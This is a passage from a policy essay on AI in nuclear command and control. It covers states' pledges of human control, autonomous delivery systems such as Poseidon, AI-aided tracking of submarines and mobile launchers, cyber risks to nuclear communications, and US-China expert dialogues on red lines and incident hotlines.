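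The Trump administration has not replaced the review. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators in March 2026 that he did not plan a new formal review and that he thought the declaratory policy of Trump's first term was "very good", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won’t Update Nuclear Posture Review*. The Pentagon has instead undertaken a less formal "nuclear strategy review", according to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026).

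In May 2026, the Trump administration repeated the pledge in a national report for the NPT Review Conference. As Clarke quotes it, the United States would keep a human in the loop, in all cases, "for informing and executing the President's decisions" on starting or ending nuclear use. The pledge might otherwise have been in doubt, since Trump's earlier review dates from 2018.

The new version omits the phrase "all actions critical to". The omission could widen the promise, because officials can no longer exempt an action by calling it non-critical. It could also narrow the promise, because one person somewhere in the process of informing the president might now be enough. Or the drafters may just have wanted a shorter sentence. Depending on the reading, the imagined system would need someone to check every important step or only one.

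Congress has legislated more narrowly. The U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* makes it American policy that AI should not weaken the principle that carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use requires "positive human actions". Biden signed the act on 23 December 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *Defense Policy Bill Sets Stage for Nuclear Expansion*. The principle covers carrying out a decision but not the advice that leads to it. Congress also encouraged the careful use of AI to secure early-warning networks and make planning more efficient. The section contains no test of compliance and no penalty.

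In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a stricter rule in a draft defence bill, which would prohibit the use of AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the committee left out a ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. The imagined system would be legal under the committee's text, but Gillibrand's ban could prohibit it if ranking the responses involved choosing targets.

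The committee also tried to define "appropriate levels of human judgment", which had lacked a clear meaning. Its draft would require that people be able to supervise a system, intervene or shut it down, and take manual control. Controllers would receive adequate monitoring data, and the military would keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. Separately, in a memorandum of 5 June, Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise its directive on autonomy in weapons, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026). He ordered the Pentagon to adopt advanced AI faster while keeping the systems controllable and accountable.

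The head of US Strategic Command said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission because they helped it interpret vast streams of data. Daryl Kimball quoted the remark in his speech *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Arms Control Association, 2026). Such use is compatible with the pledge, but it means that human control increasingly depends on what people do with information that software has already processed.

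### What the debate on autonomous weapons lent

Much of this vocabulary comes from a debate about conventional weapons. Since 2014, states have discussed lethal autonomous weapons under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and in the UN General Assembly. In 2015 the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed that people keep significant control over a weapon's critical functions, which it defined as selecting and attacking targets.

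A 2024 UN report, which Su and colleagues summarise, lists what states thought human operators need. Operators should know enough about the weapon and its surroundings to comply with international law. They should be able to limit its tasks and targets, and where, for how long and on what scale it operates. They should also be able to change its mission, interrupt it or switch it off.

The most useful practice to borrow is asking what a person must know and be able to do at each critical function, which is much more specific than asking whether a human is in the loop. For the imagined system, that would mean asking whether the leader can see the data behind the alarm, request a response that isn't on the list, and turn the ranking off.

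Other parts of the debate about autonomous weapons fit nuclear forces poorly. Unlike a drone, a ballistic missile cannot be recalled after launch. Planners choose most nuclear targets long before a crisis, so a rule about selecting targets would apply to staff officers in peacetime as much as to anyone on duty during an attack. The debate is also about machines that attack, whereas most of the AI under discussion for nuclear command gives advice.

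The disagreements have also carried over into the nuclear discussion. Britain argued at the UN that the right amount of human involvement varies with the weapon and its setting. The United States largely avoided the word "control" and spoke of machines carrying out the intentions of commanders and operators. It reasoned that "in the loop" suggests constant contact with a weapon from launch to impact, which is nearly impossible in practice. Russia rejected any discussion of "meaningful" control or of "forms and degrees of human involvement".

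### Positions of the other nuclear-armed states

In a defence strategy published in June 2022, the British government promised that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", however it used AI in its strategic systems. The word "political" puts elected leaders in charge but does not specify which tasks they may delegate. The strategy also predicted that new technologies would "tax the limits of human understanding and often require responses at machine speed", and the government has not explained how political control would work in those conditions. Saltini (2023), in *UK thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*, found that British official documents did not explore how AI might enter nuclear weapon systems.

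France, Britain and the United States committed to human control in a joint 2022 paper, and France cited that commitment again in its national report for the 2026 NPT conference. On autonomous weapons generally, French officials have emphasised responsibility. The defence ministry's ethics committee advised in January 2025 that the armed forces define clear chains of responsibility for command, control and execution, whatever functions an AI system performs. This would establish who is responsible for approving the imagined system's advice, but wouldn't ensure that the person had time to question it.

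China's November 2025 white paper on arms control calls for human beings to "take the ultimate responsibility" and for "all relevant weapons systems" to be under human control, to prevent unauthorised actions. This covers more than the nuclear decision that Xi and Biden discussed, but the government did not identify the relevant systems. Its stated concern about unauthorised action also does not cover a leader who follows bad advice from a machine, because the leader has the authority to act.

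Russia's position is less clear. General Sergei Karakaev, commander of its Strategic Rocket Forces, said in December 2024 that replacing a human in decisions on nuclear use was "currently impractical". That is a judgement about present technology, and it could change as AI improves. He also said that nuclear weapons need "constant human attention" because of their "colossal power", a reason that would still apply if AI improved.

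In a comment to the UN the same month, Russia called human control over weapons with AI "an important constraint" and held the human decision-maker responsible for any use of force. But it opposed putting terms such as "predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability" into international agreements, because international law does not define them clearly. A list of destabilising attributes would consist largely of the kind of terms Russia opposes. Opacity, for example, is roughly the opposite of explainability, and a warning system that raises false alarms is unreliable. Informal talks might still be possible, and could help to define these terms.

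Russia and India, two of the four states without a clear official position in October 2025, have since said a little more. In its report to the 2026 NPT conference, Russia wrote that human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", in an unofficial machine translation that Clarke quotes. This is a weaker standard than having a human in the loop for every critical action. India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". Until then, the Indian discussion of human oversight had been mainly among retired officers and academics.

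Pakistan has used the strongest term, supporting "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" in a submission to the UN and urging all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it. Russia rejects the word "meaningful". For autonomous weapons in general, Pakistan has proposed that each country set up a mechanism to oversee their use, investigate problems and provide redress.

Israel and North Korea have made no comparable statement. Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, so it could hardly promise to keep them under human control. North Korea adopted a law in 2022 that provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if a hostile attack endangers its command system. "Automatically" could mean that officers have standing orders to fire, rather than that a machine would launch the weapons. People would then carry out the launch, but the leader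 would have made the decision in advance. A pledge of human control might permit this, even though nobody would be weighing the situation at the time.

*Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026) cites earlier research by Saltini showing that the five NPT nuclear-weapon states all stress human control but differ over what AI may do in early warning, intelligence and decision support. They agree most firmly on human control of the final order to use nuclear weapons, which none of them has publicly proposed to automate.

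### Russia's idea of deterrence

Zatsepina argues that a state's understanding of deterrence shapes how it will use AI and how it will interpret a rival's use of it. In the usual Western sense, deterrence is a threat to respond if the other side attacks. The Russian term, *strategicheskoe sderzhivanie*, is closer to "strategic restraining" or "holding back". It covers continuous nuclear, conventional, diplomatic and information measures in peace and war, including early action to stop a rival's move. Under Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine, keeping an adversary uncertain about the scale, time and place of retaliation is also useful.

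Russian military thinkers add the idea of reflexive control, which means shaping the information an opponent receives so that the opponent's own reasoning leads to the choice Russia prefers. This requires a detailed understanding of how the opponent thinks. If the opponent relies on software to interpret a crisis, that software becomes another thing to understand and influence.

The main danger in Zatsepina's account is inadvertent escalation by systems that work as intended but rest on mistaken assumptions about the rival. Suppose Russia disperses its mobile missile launchers in a crisis to restrain NATO. A Western system whose designers treated dispersal as preparation for an attack reports that war is near. NATO sends a reassuring message, but Russian software, designed to assume such messages are manipulation, gives it little weight. Both systems would pass tests against their own specifications.

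This difference would complicate talks about opacity in particular. A Western delegation might describe opacity as a defect to reduce, while a Russian one might see an advantage in leaving rivals unsure what its systems do. But Russia could want models that its own operators can explain and still want to hide its capabilities from foreigners, so the delegations would need to establish early which kind of opacity they meant.

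Zatsepina analyses concepts and makes no claim about what Russia has installed. The contrast with the West may also be too sharp. The 2018 American review, whose policy Colby praised in 2026, reserved nuclear use for "extreme circumstances", which leaves an adversary with a lot of uncertainty. Some Russian thinking on delegation also resembles American policy. Zatsepina quotes a group of Russian Defence Ministry experts who wrote in 2021 that decisions on using strategic nuclear forces should "definitely" have AI support, with officials making the final decision.

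### Poseidon and a ban on autonomous delivery systems

Autonomy can also begin after a leader has decided to use a nuclear weapon. In 2018 Putin presented Poseidon, an uncrewed, nuclear-armed underwater craft, and in October 2025 he announced that Russia had tested it under nuclear power. A person would presumably order its launch, so Russia could deploy it and still claim that humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

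A ballistic missile also travels without human help, but it follows a largely predetermined path and lands within about half an hour. An underwater craft covering 8,000 kilometres at 80 kilometres an hour would arrive just over four days after the leader's decision to launch it. During that time it might have to navigate around obstacles and avoid pursuers. The war might also end, and the craft could be difficult to call back because seawater blocks most radio signals.

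Such a slow craft would be a poor weapon for a surprise attack on missile silos, so it gives a rival little reason to strike first. It could even strengthen Russia's second strike by avoiding missile defences. The greater risks are an accident, a navigation error or an attack that nobody can call off.

Su and colleagues proposed an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems as a near-term goal. They wrote that no such system was thought to be in operation yet, so governments could act before the technology spread. They added that the ban might have to cover every platform able to carry either conventional or nuclear weapons. Otherwise a state could call its autonomous bomber conventional and keep the option of arming it with a nuclear bomb.

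The ban would have the advantage of covering a recognisable class of weapons. But it may be less achievable than Su and colleagues hope, because Russia would have to abandon or redesign Poseidon while most other nuclear-armed states gave up nothing comparable. Covering all dual-capable platforms would spread the concessions more evenly, but would also restrict conventional drones that several states want. Negotiators would also have to define "autonomous", because a cruise missile that corrects its course by comparing the ground below with a stored map already navigates without human help. They might distinguish such missiles from Poseidon by how long a weapon travels, whether it can choose a new route or target, and whether anyone can recall it. The first two criteria resemble the limits on duration and targets in the UN's list for autonomous weapons.

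### An illusion of safety or a useful minimum

Saltini and Pan, whom Su and colleagues quote, wrote in 2024 that promises of human control offer "little more than an illusion of safety" unless they come with benchmarks and a framework for governing the systems. A person may make the final decision after a machine has already narrowed the options. Suppose planners have prepared 40 responses and the system shows the leader three. The leader can choose freely among those three, but the software has excluded the other 37. If waiting for more evidence is not on the list, a leader with a few minutes left may never consider it, even if they are sceptical of the software. Automation bias would make this worse.

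Kimball argues that the speed AI makes possible may weaken human oversight of nuclear decisions and also of the peacetime plans that support them. If software helped write the 40 responses, it would have influenced the outcome long before the alarm.

Presidents have long chosen from short lists of options prepared by officers, who have their own habits and interests. But a president can ask a general why an option is missing, and two generals can disagree in the president's presence. An opaque model that ranks responses is harder to question, and advisers who all consult the same model may disagree less.

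The pledge to keep a person in control of nuclear launch is more than a formality because it rules out something governments might otherwise want. An attacker may doubt that surviving leaders would order millions of deaths once deterrence had failed, and a machine that retaliates by itself would remove that doubt. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union partly automated retaliation with Perimeter, a system for passing on launch orders if an attack had destroyed the leadership, though by most accounts a small crew still had to take the last step.

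A rule that keeps humans in control of the launch order also attracts support from people who disagree about much else. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, wants the Pentagon to use AI, including language models, to understand how conflicts escalate, but thinks the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits. Such a rule is also relatively clear. An engineer with access to a system can check whether it can fire without human action, but it is much harder to tell whether its summaries have steered a leader towards firing.

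Some governments without nuclear weapons object to the principle of human control itself. Su and colleagues report that officials from these governments said in closed meetings that insisting on human control might legitimise a human decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States left the principle out of a 2023 declaration on military AI when it sought other countries' support. The objection is about whether anyone should use nuclear weapons at all, so a better definition of control would not answer it.

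The critics and defenders of the pledge disagree less than they appear to. Saltini and Pan object to a promise without benchmarks, but a government can keep the pledge as a minimum and add benchmarks to it. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for cooperative security agreements that turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. For the imagined system, these might include showing the leader the evidence behind the alarm, always listing the option to wait, and recording why the software ranked the responses as it did. A state could adopt all three on its own, but promising them to a rival would be harder because the state would have to discuss how its command system presents choices to its leader.

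## AI that finds or disables retaliatory forces

A rival's AI could weaken a state's deterrent without any link to nuclear command, even if both governments kept people in charge of every nuclear decision. Software that helps a navy locate submarines, or helps hackers disrupt the radio links to them, reduces the retaliation an attacker has to expect. A system that tracks hidden missiles is worrying because it might work, whereas opacity and autonomy are worrying mainly because a system might fail.

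In a March 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace described three ways to defeat a second strike. AI could help with all three. An attacker could destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, which strategists call a splendid first strike. It could disable the nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems that carry the order to retaliate. Or it could build missile defences strong enough to stop any weapons that survived.

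### From sensor to target

Finding a hidden missile starts with collecting data, which has become much cheaper. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, two French satellites could photograph a given place once a day, according to Fetter and Sankaran's *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (2024). The 21 satellites owned by the company Planet average six visits a day, and Planet planned to reach up to 30 visits a day. Militaries also use radar satellites, drones, intercepted radio traffic and underwater microphones. Winter-Levy said that the United States probably already collects more data than its analysts can go through.

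The next step, data fusion, combines these sources, and AI contributes most here. A radar image might show a truck-sized object under trees, which could be a missile launcher or a timber lorry. An intercepted signal places a missile unit somewhere in the same valley, and a photograph from the previous evening shows fresh tyre tracks on a forest road. None of these proves much alone, but software could weigh them together for thousands of sites at once. Images to train the software are easy to find, since China parades its launchers through Beijing. Surveillance flights also supply data to train better detection software, according to an article on the website War on the Rocks.

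The attacker then has to keep track of the launcher, because it moves. Suppose the launcher can drive at 60 kilometres an hour in any direction, and one nuclear warhead destroys any launcher within three kilometres. Analysts take 30 minutes to recognise the launcher in an image, and the attacker's missile takes another 30 to arrive. By then the launcher could be anywhere within 60 kilometres, and covering that circle would take at least 400 warheads. If software recognises the launcher immediately, the radius falls to 30 kilometres and the number of warheads to 100. A missile from a submarine close to the coast might arrive in ten minutes, which would reduce the number to 12. These figures are invented, and real launchers mostly keep to roads. But the area to attack grows with the square of the delay, so even a modest gain in processing speed greatly reduces the number of warheads needed.

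Submarines are much harder to find. Radar barely penetrates seawater, so navies mostly listen for them, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. Software might pick out a faint trace by combining sonar, measurements of the slight magnetic disturbance caused by a steel hull, and satellite radar images of the wake on the surface. Horowitz adds that sensors laid across a chokepoint, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could detect passing submarines.

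### Four submarines

Suppose a state has four missile submarines at sea and a rival finds each of them with probability p, destroying any that it finds. If the four searches are independent, the rival finds all of them with probability p⁴, so:

P(at least one survives) = 1 − p⁴

The last column of the table shows the opposite extreme, in which a single method finds either all four or none.

| Chance of finding each submarine | At least one survives, independent searches | At least one survives, all found or none |
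|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 50% |
| 75% | 68% | 25% |
| 90% | 34% | 10% |
| 99% | 4% | 1% |

Suppose a state has four submarines and a rival has a 90% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The rival still has about a one in three chance of missing at least one and facing retaliation. A single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy. To be 99% sure of finding all four, the rival would need about a 99.75% chance of finding each one.

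Independence is a reasonable assumption if the rival finds submarines through unrelated faults or mistakes, such as a noisy pump or a careless radio message. It fails if the rival learns to detect something all the submarines share, such as their wake. At p = 0.5, the chance that at least one survives then drops from 94% to 50%, although each submarine is as hard to find as before and the average number of survivors is still two.

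Building more submarines does little to protect against a breakthrough that exposes the whole fleet. Suppose each of four submarines has an independent 50% chance of being found, and there is also a 20% chance that the rival has secretly made such a breakthrough. The chance that at least one submarine survives is then 75%. Doubling the fleet raises this to just under 80%, and no number of submarines could raise it above 80%. Adding a force of land-based mobile missiles to the original four submarines would raise the chance that something survives to about 88%, if the missile force has an even chance of surviving and the breakthrough doesn't affect it.

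AI makes a shared weakness more plausible, because a navy can run one trained model on recordings from every ocean. Winter-Levy observed that rivals would see a state filling the sea with sensors, but might not see it get much better at processing the data it already collects.

### Who fears what

A May 2024 paper from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, also recommended road-mobile intercontinental missiles, according to Su and colleagues. They say the paper proposed these missiles as a remedy after warning that AI, quantum computing, better sensors and autonomous systems were improving anti-submarine warfare enough to threaten American submarines. The Heritage Foundation (2024) cites two bipartisan study groups that also saw merit in making part of the land-based force mobile. Winter-Levy thinks the American public would not accept nuclear missiles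 on its highways.

China and Russia already have mobile launchers. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing wrote in 2018 that both countries increasingly feared technology for tracking these launchers, and expected it to threaten their ability to retaliate once it matured. The Livermore paper proposes protecting the United States from AI with the kind of weapon that China and Russia fear AI will expose. These positions are less contradictory than they sound, because an attacker would have to solve two different problems at the same time.

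*China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan, 2026) describes Chinese analysts' concern that American surveillance with AI could detect nuclear launch facilities at sea as well as on land. It also quotes a study which found that China had itself placed advanced sensors in the oceans and in space, with the eventual aim of tracking American submarines around the world. In Britain, which relies entirely on submarines for its nuclear deterrent, a House of Lords committee acknowledged in 2023 that AI could threaten second-strike forces and make an adversary more likely to use nuclear weapons first in a crisis.

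These documents are good evidence of fear, which can itself be destabilising, but weaker evidence that anyone can find the submarines. Papers that argue for a new missile also tend to emphasise the weaknesses of existing forces.

### Why hiding may still work

Horowitz doubts that underwater drones will make the oceans transparent. The drones would have to be quiet and stay at sea for long periods, but small vehicles carry little power and communicate poorly underwater. Even to monitor the chokepoints that British and Chinese submarines have to use, a navy would need so many sensors that batteries and miniature electronics, as well as AI, would have to improve.

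A country hiding its nuclear forces would also respond. Lalwani and Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that it could play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers, hang netting over roads or build decoy launchers. None of these measures requires advanced AI. Winter-Levy cited a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable second-strike forces for at least the next 20 years.

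An attacker could not rehearse a disarming strike against the real targets, and it might lose several cities if it made a mistake. Sethi (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability*, argues that no attacker could be certain of success and that this uncertainty preserves the foundation of deterrence.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, thinks cost has been the main obstacle to finding and disabling retaliatory forces. Aerospace companies spend much of their money on engineering and administration, which AI could largely automate. Pimpale suggests that by the mid-2030s, a country with a large AI lead might build military hardware for about a tenth of the present cost. It could afford a dense network of radar satellites to spot submarine wakes and mobile launchers, laser satellites to detect submarines down to about 200 metres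 in clear weather, and drones to follow them. It could also afford tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit to shoot down any missiles that survived to be launched. A country without comparable AI would still pay today's price for each new silo or submarine.

This is a good answer to the objection that the attacker needs too many sensors. It is less convincing on decoys, because nets and loudspeakers are also cheap for the country that is behind. The attacker would also be risking its cities by relying on satellites, drones and interceptors that nobody had used together against a real fleet.

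Still, confident forecasts that submarines are safe deserve some caution. Horowitz cites a 2017 survey in which AI researchers estimated, on average, that an algorithm able to do mathematical research was about 45 years away. Nine years later, Pimpale cited mathematical discoveries that OpenAI had already made. Faster progress in AI won't change the physics of seawater, but it could shorten the 20 years that Stefanick expects. Horowitz accepts that the danger would grow if AI and related technologies advanced faster than most experts assume.

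A country has gained a temporary advantage in finding a rival's nuclear forces before. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt. According to Winter-Levy, the American advantage still never came close to allowing a first strike that would have left the Soviet Union unable to retaliate.

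Strategists disagree about whether an attacker gains much unless it can destroy a rival's entire arsenal. If AI allowed it to destroy 95 of a rival's 100 missiles, most academic theorists would say this changes little, since the remaining five could still devastate five cities. The competing view, damage limitation, has long been American policy. It holds that losing two cities is very different from losing 20, and that a state that can limit its losses can make more credible threats. A rival of such a state has reason to worry even about tracking that is far from perfect.

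The rival also has to guess how good the tracking is. Sethi quotes a 2018 RAND Corporation report's warning that AI might destabilise deterrence because it "works just well enough to feed uncertainty". A state that assumes the tracking is good may drive its launchers faster or let lower-ranking commanders order a launch, and either makes accidents more likely.

### Attacks on warning and communications

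An attacker that can't find every weapon might instead try to block the order to use them, or the warning that would prompt that order. In a paper for the Federation of American Scientists (2026), Peter Hays writes that the move from analogue to digital equipment in American nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) offers more speed and resilience but creates unprecedented vulnerabilities to cyber, space and electronic attack.

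Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to threaten nuclear command, control and communications. An attack might disable early warning or disrupt orders, and even a short delay could give an attacker time to reach submarines and launchers. Pimpale thinks hackers are unlikely to break into a launch-on-warning system outright, but thinks AI could find flaws that let them confuse or delay it. A ten-minute delay would matter a great deal to a state that had only 30 minutes to respond.

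The attacker would face several obstacles. American nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of more than 150 systems, and nuclear-armed states try to run theirs on different software and frequencies so that one flaw does not disable everything. Hackers can't test their malware on the real network without seeming to start a war. Cutting off the leadership might not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may order retaliation. The commander opens it after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country.

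Cyber operations can be dangerous even if nobody plans a first strike. Spying on a warning network and preparing to disable it both begin with secret access, so a state that discovers an intruder can't easily tell which the intruder is doing. The intruder may also be a third party trying to provoke a war, a risk that Chinese and American experts have jointly identified.

Satellites are another target, because many NC3 systems depend on them for early warning and communications. The technology that threatens mobile launchers may also help defenders protect these functions. Fetter and Sankaran expect states to be able to replace a few large warning satellites in high orbits with big constellations in low orbits. The loss of one satellite, which leaves a serious gap in coverage when there are only four, would hardly matter in a constellation of 400.

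Su and colleagues report that Ukrainian drones with AI guidance hit Russian early-warning radar sites, early-warning aircraft and strategic bombers in 2024 and 2025. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. The attacks show that a country without nuclear weapons can use conventional ones to damage equipment that Russia would need in a nuclear war. They are weaker evidence that hidden forces are vulnerable, because radar sites don't move and the bombers were parked on airfields. It is also unclear how much damage the drones would have done without AI.

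In November 2024 Russia revised its nuclear doctrine on how it might respond to aggression by a non-nuclear state backed by a nuclear-armed one. Such attacks are hard to address in talks among nuclear-armed states, because an agreement to spare warning radars would not bind a non-nuclear state such as Ukraine.

### Confidence and the temptation to automate

A state that loses confidence in its second strike may also change how it uses AI in its own nuclear forces. Horowitz predicts that confident states will use AI more cautiously, because it adds speed and endurance but reduces reliability. A state that expects to lose its weapons or leaders within minutes may decide that the risk is worth taking.

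Senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in core nuclear functions. Horowitz thinks this may be partly because they are confident that their country could retaliate after a nuclear attack. Russia, which sees its conventional forces as weaker than America's and may rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war, has shown interest in uncrewed submarines and bombers. By the same logic, automation might appeal to North Korea or even Pakistan.

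The argument is plausible, but these cases support it only loosely. Russia has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals, including submarines and mobile launchers, and is developing Poseidon anyway. A government's confidence in the safety of its weapons may matter more than their actual safety, but to test this, researchers would have to measure that confidence without inferring it from the weapons the government builds. Horowitz also suggests another motive, that an autocrat may want fewer people involved in a launch for fear that officers might refuse an order.

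If Horowitz is right, a state that gets better at tracking its rival's weapons also endangers itself. Suppose the United States became much better at finding Chinese launchers, and China responded by adopting launch on warning and automating part of the process. The United States could then limit the damage in a deliberate war somewhat better, but a false alarm in Beijing would be more likely to trigger a launch that destroyed American cities.

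### One side's threat, the other's advantage

Tracking is a harder subject for talks than false alarms. Neither side benefits from a warning system that reports imaginary attacks, whoever owns it, but accurate tracking of mobile launchers gives the tracking state a military advantage and threatens the state that owns the launchers. Such a system is destabilising because it combines accuracy, wide coverage and fast processing, which militaries want in almost any surveillance system.

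A limit on tracking would also hamper conventional military surveillance. Fetter and Sankaran point out that states are building the new satellite constellations for routine military needs, even though rivals may fear for their nuclear forces. A state that cut back its satellites to reassure a rival that its missiles were safe would also see less of that rival's ships and tanks.

Pimpale concludes that the leading country has no incentive to sign a treaty from which only its rival would gain, and that arms control has worked only where it burdened both sides equally. This is too pessimistic, because the leader would also gain if a treaty kept its rival from adopting launch on warning. Pimpale expects rivals to rely more on launch on warning if they think AI is undermining their deterrents. The weaker side may be reluctant too. Horowitz warns that states with less secure second-strike forces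 may refuse even an agreement to keep humans in control of launches, because automatic retaliation is worth most to them.

Talks may go better where both sides are vulnerable. China and the United States each have reason to fear the other's underwater sensors, though China has more, because its submarines have to pass through chokepoints to reach the open ocean and American ones don't. Sethi proposes prohibiting cyberattacks on nuclear command, control and communications and on leaders' crisis communication channels. A state that accepted this ban would give up a form of attack that it could not test beforehand and that might provoke the retaliation it was meant to prevent. Even in a war, each government would probably want the other's leader to be able to get accurate information and order the missile crews to stand down.

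## How experts have tried to list and rank destabilising attributes

The governments of nuclear-armed states have jointly said little about any property of AI except autonomy. Experts from the same countries, mostly academics, retired officers and former officials, have listed dangers in much more detail in unofficial talks, often called track two dialogues. They can explore ideas there without committing their governments, and no government has to act on their lists.

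### Two glossaries and a set of red lines

The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing began a dialogue on AI and national security in October 2019. They had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, an essay collection from the Tsinghua centre.

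According to Brookings (2025), the participants realised early in the talks that without shared definitions they could not be sure what the other side meant. Each team therefore wrote its own glossary. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* gives the American experts' definitions, and the Tsinghua centre publishes the Chinese ones. The first versions came out in August 2024, and the project added terms in March 2025 and January 2026.

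Two parallel glossaries are easier to produce than one because neither side has to compromise on a definition. They also let negotiators see where the two sides differ before a joint text uses the same word with two meanings, but they do not resolve those differences. In October 2025, Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* noted that the two sides had not agreed on a single glossary. The American terms did not include "meaningful human control", which the Chinese side had begun to define. The additions of January 2026 may have changed this, but in September 2026 a Chinese participant was still asking for a shared definition.

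Participants in the dialogue found that they agreed on keeping humans in control of nuclear launch decisions. Brookings connects the dialogue with Biden and Xi's endorsement of that principle in November 2024. It is hard to know how much the dialogue contributed, since Britain, France and the United States had already made similar commitments in 2022. It may have helped by showing American officials that Chinese experts accepted the principle.

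In the June 2026 collection, Qi Haotian of Peking University comes closest to listing destabilising attributes. Qi names shorter decision times, opaque algorithms, unreliable data, and reconnaissance that threatens the weaker side's second strike.

Qi also distinguishes three levels at which these properties matter. On the battlefield, the effects of faster intelligence are fairly limited, although they can spread. At the level of theatre command, the same speed could turn an isolated incident into a confrontation before commanders can contain it. At the strategic level, it affects nuclear deterrence. Qi argues that militaries are building AI into many points of a large system of people and machines at this level, so deciding who controls nuclear launch does not solve the problem.

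In September 2026, two other members of the dialogue made more concrete proposals in a pair of essays, published by Brookings as *Advancing human control of military AI*. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) summarises them. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's NC3 systems or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or come under someone else's control, and the victim might not be able to tell whether its rival had ordered the attack.

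Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai proposed explicit red lines that would bar AI from independently deciding to use nuclear weapons or autonomously attacking nuclear command systems, and would protect energy, finance and healthcare. Jiang also asked for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries could not use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy.

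Both essays concentrate on autonomy, and both would apparently still allow a general to order a cyberattack on the other side's nuclear command. None of the proposals in AsiaOne's account would limit the tracking of hidden missiles, which Qi considers a threat to the second strike. Perhaps this is because tracking, unlike an accidental attack, gives one side an advantage.

Neither government has publicly endorsed the essays, but the two have since made plans for an emergency incident channel, which resembles Jiang's idea of a military hotline for AI incidents. A November 2026 Brookings event, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?*, was partly about those plans.

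Qi had suggested that officials use such a channel to find out whether a dangerous anomaly was real, confined to one place, the result of spoofing, or spreading, and leave blame for later. Each message would follow a short template giving the time of the anomaly, the sector affected, the sender's confidence about its origin, any signs of spoofing, and what the sender had done to contain it. For example, an American officer might report that an automated network-defence tool had probed Chinese satellite servers between 02:10 and 02:25, that nobody had ordered this, and that engineers had switched the tool off.

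Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that hotlines with China work well. AsiaOne cites Freeman's example of February 2023, when Chinese officials refused to take American calls about a suspected spy balloon. Freeman thinks nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leadership has decided how to respond, which may take days. A template might help a little, because leaders could approve it in advance and a duty officer could fill it in. But the officer would still need permission to send it during a crisis.

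### An earlier study of cyberattacks on nuclear command

Chinese and American experts had already examined a related problem: how cyber operations against nuclear command systems could lead to war. *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Levite, Lyu et al., April 2021) followed a three-year dialogue between the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies. It covers hacking in general, where the victim also has to guess the purpose of an intrusion.

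The study found that both countries underestimated the risk and had no effective mechanism for dealing with it, according to the South China Morning Post. Perkovich and Levite, who co-wrote the study, added separately in *How Cyber Ops Increase the Risk of Accidental Nuclear War* (2021) that neither country had to wait for the other before taking precautions. Countries can also adopt many AI safeguards on their own. If experts identify a property that makes a warning system dangerous to its owner, the owner has a reason to fix it with or without an agreement.

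American and Chinese technical and military experts reviewed the work, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The Chinese edition, *关于中美建立网络-核指挥控制与通信系统稳定性的报告* (Levite, Lyu and colleagues, 2021), describes the Shanghai institute's cyberspace centre as serving China's highest decision-making bodies in cyber and foreign affairs. China's National Defence University, part of the armed forces, helped found the centre in 2018. This suggests that the findings could reach officials, but not that officials adopted them.

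Some of the same people also took part in the discussion of AI. Lu Chuanying, a member of the Chinese team, later wrote about the opacity of AI in nuclear control systems and contributed to the 2026 Tsinghua collection.

### Experts from the five NPT nuclear-weapon states

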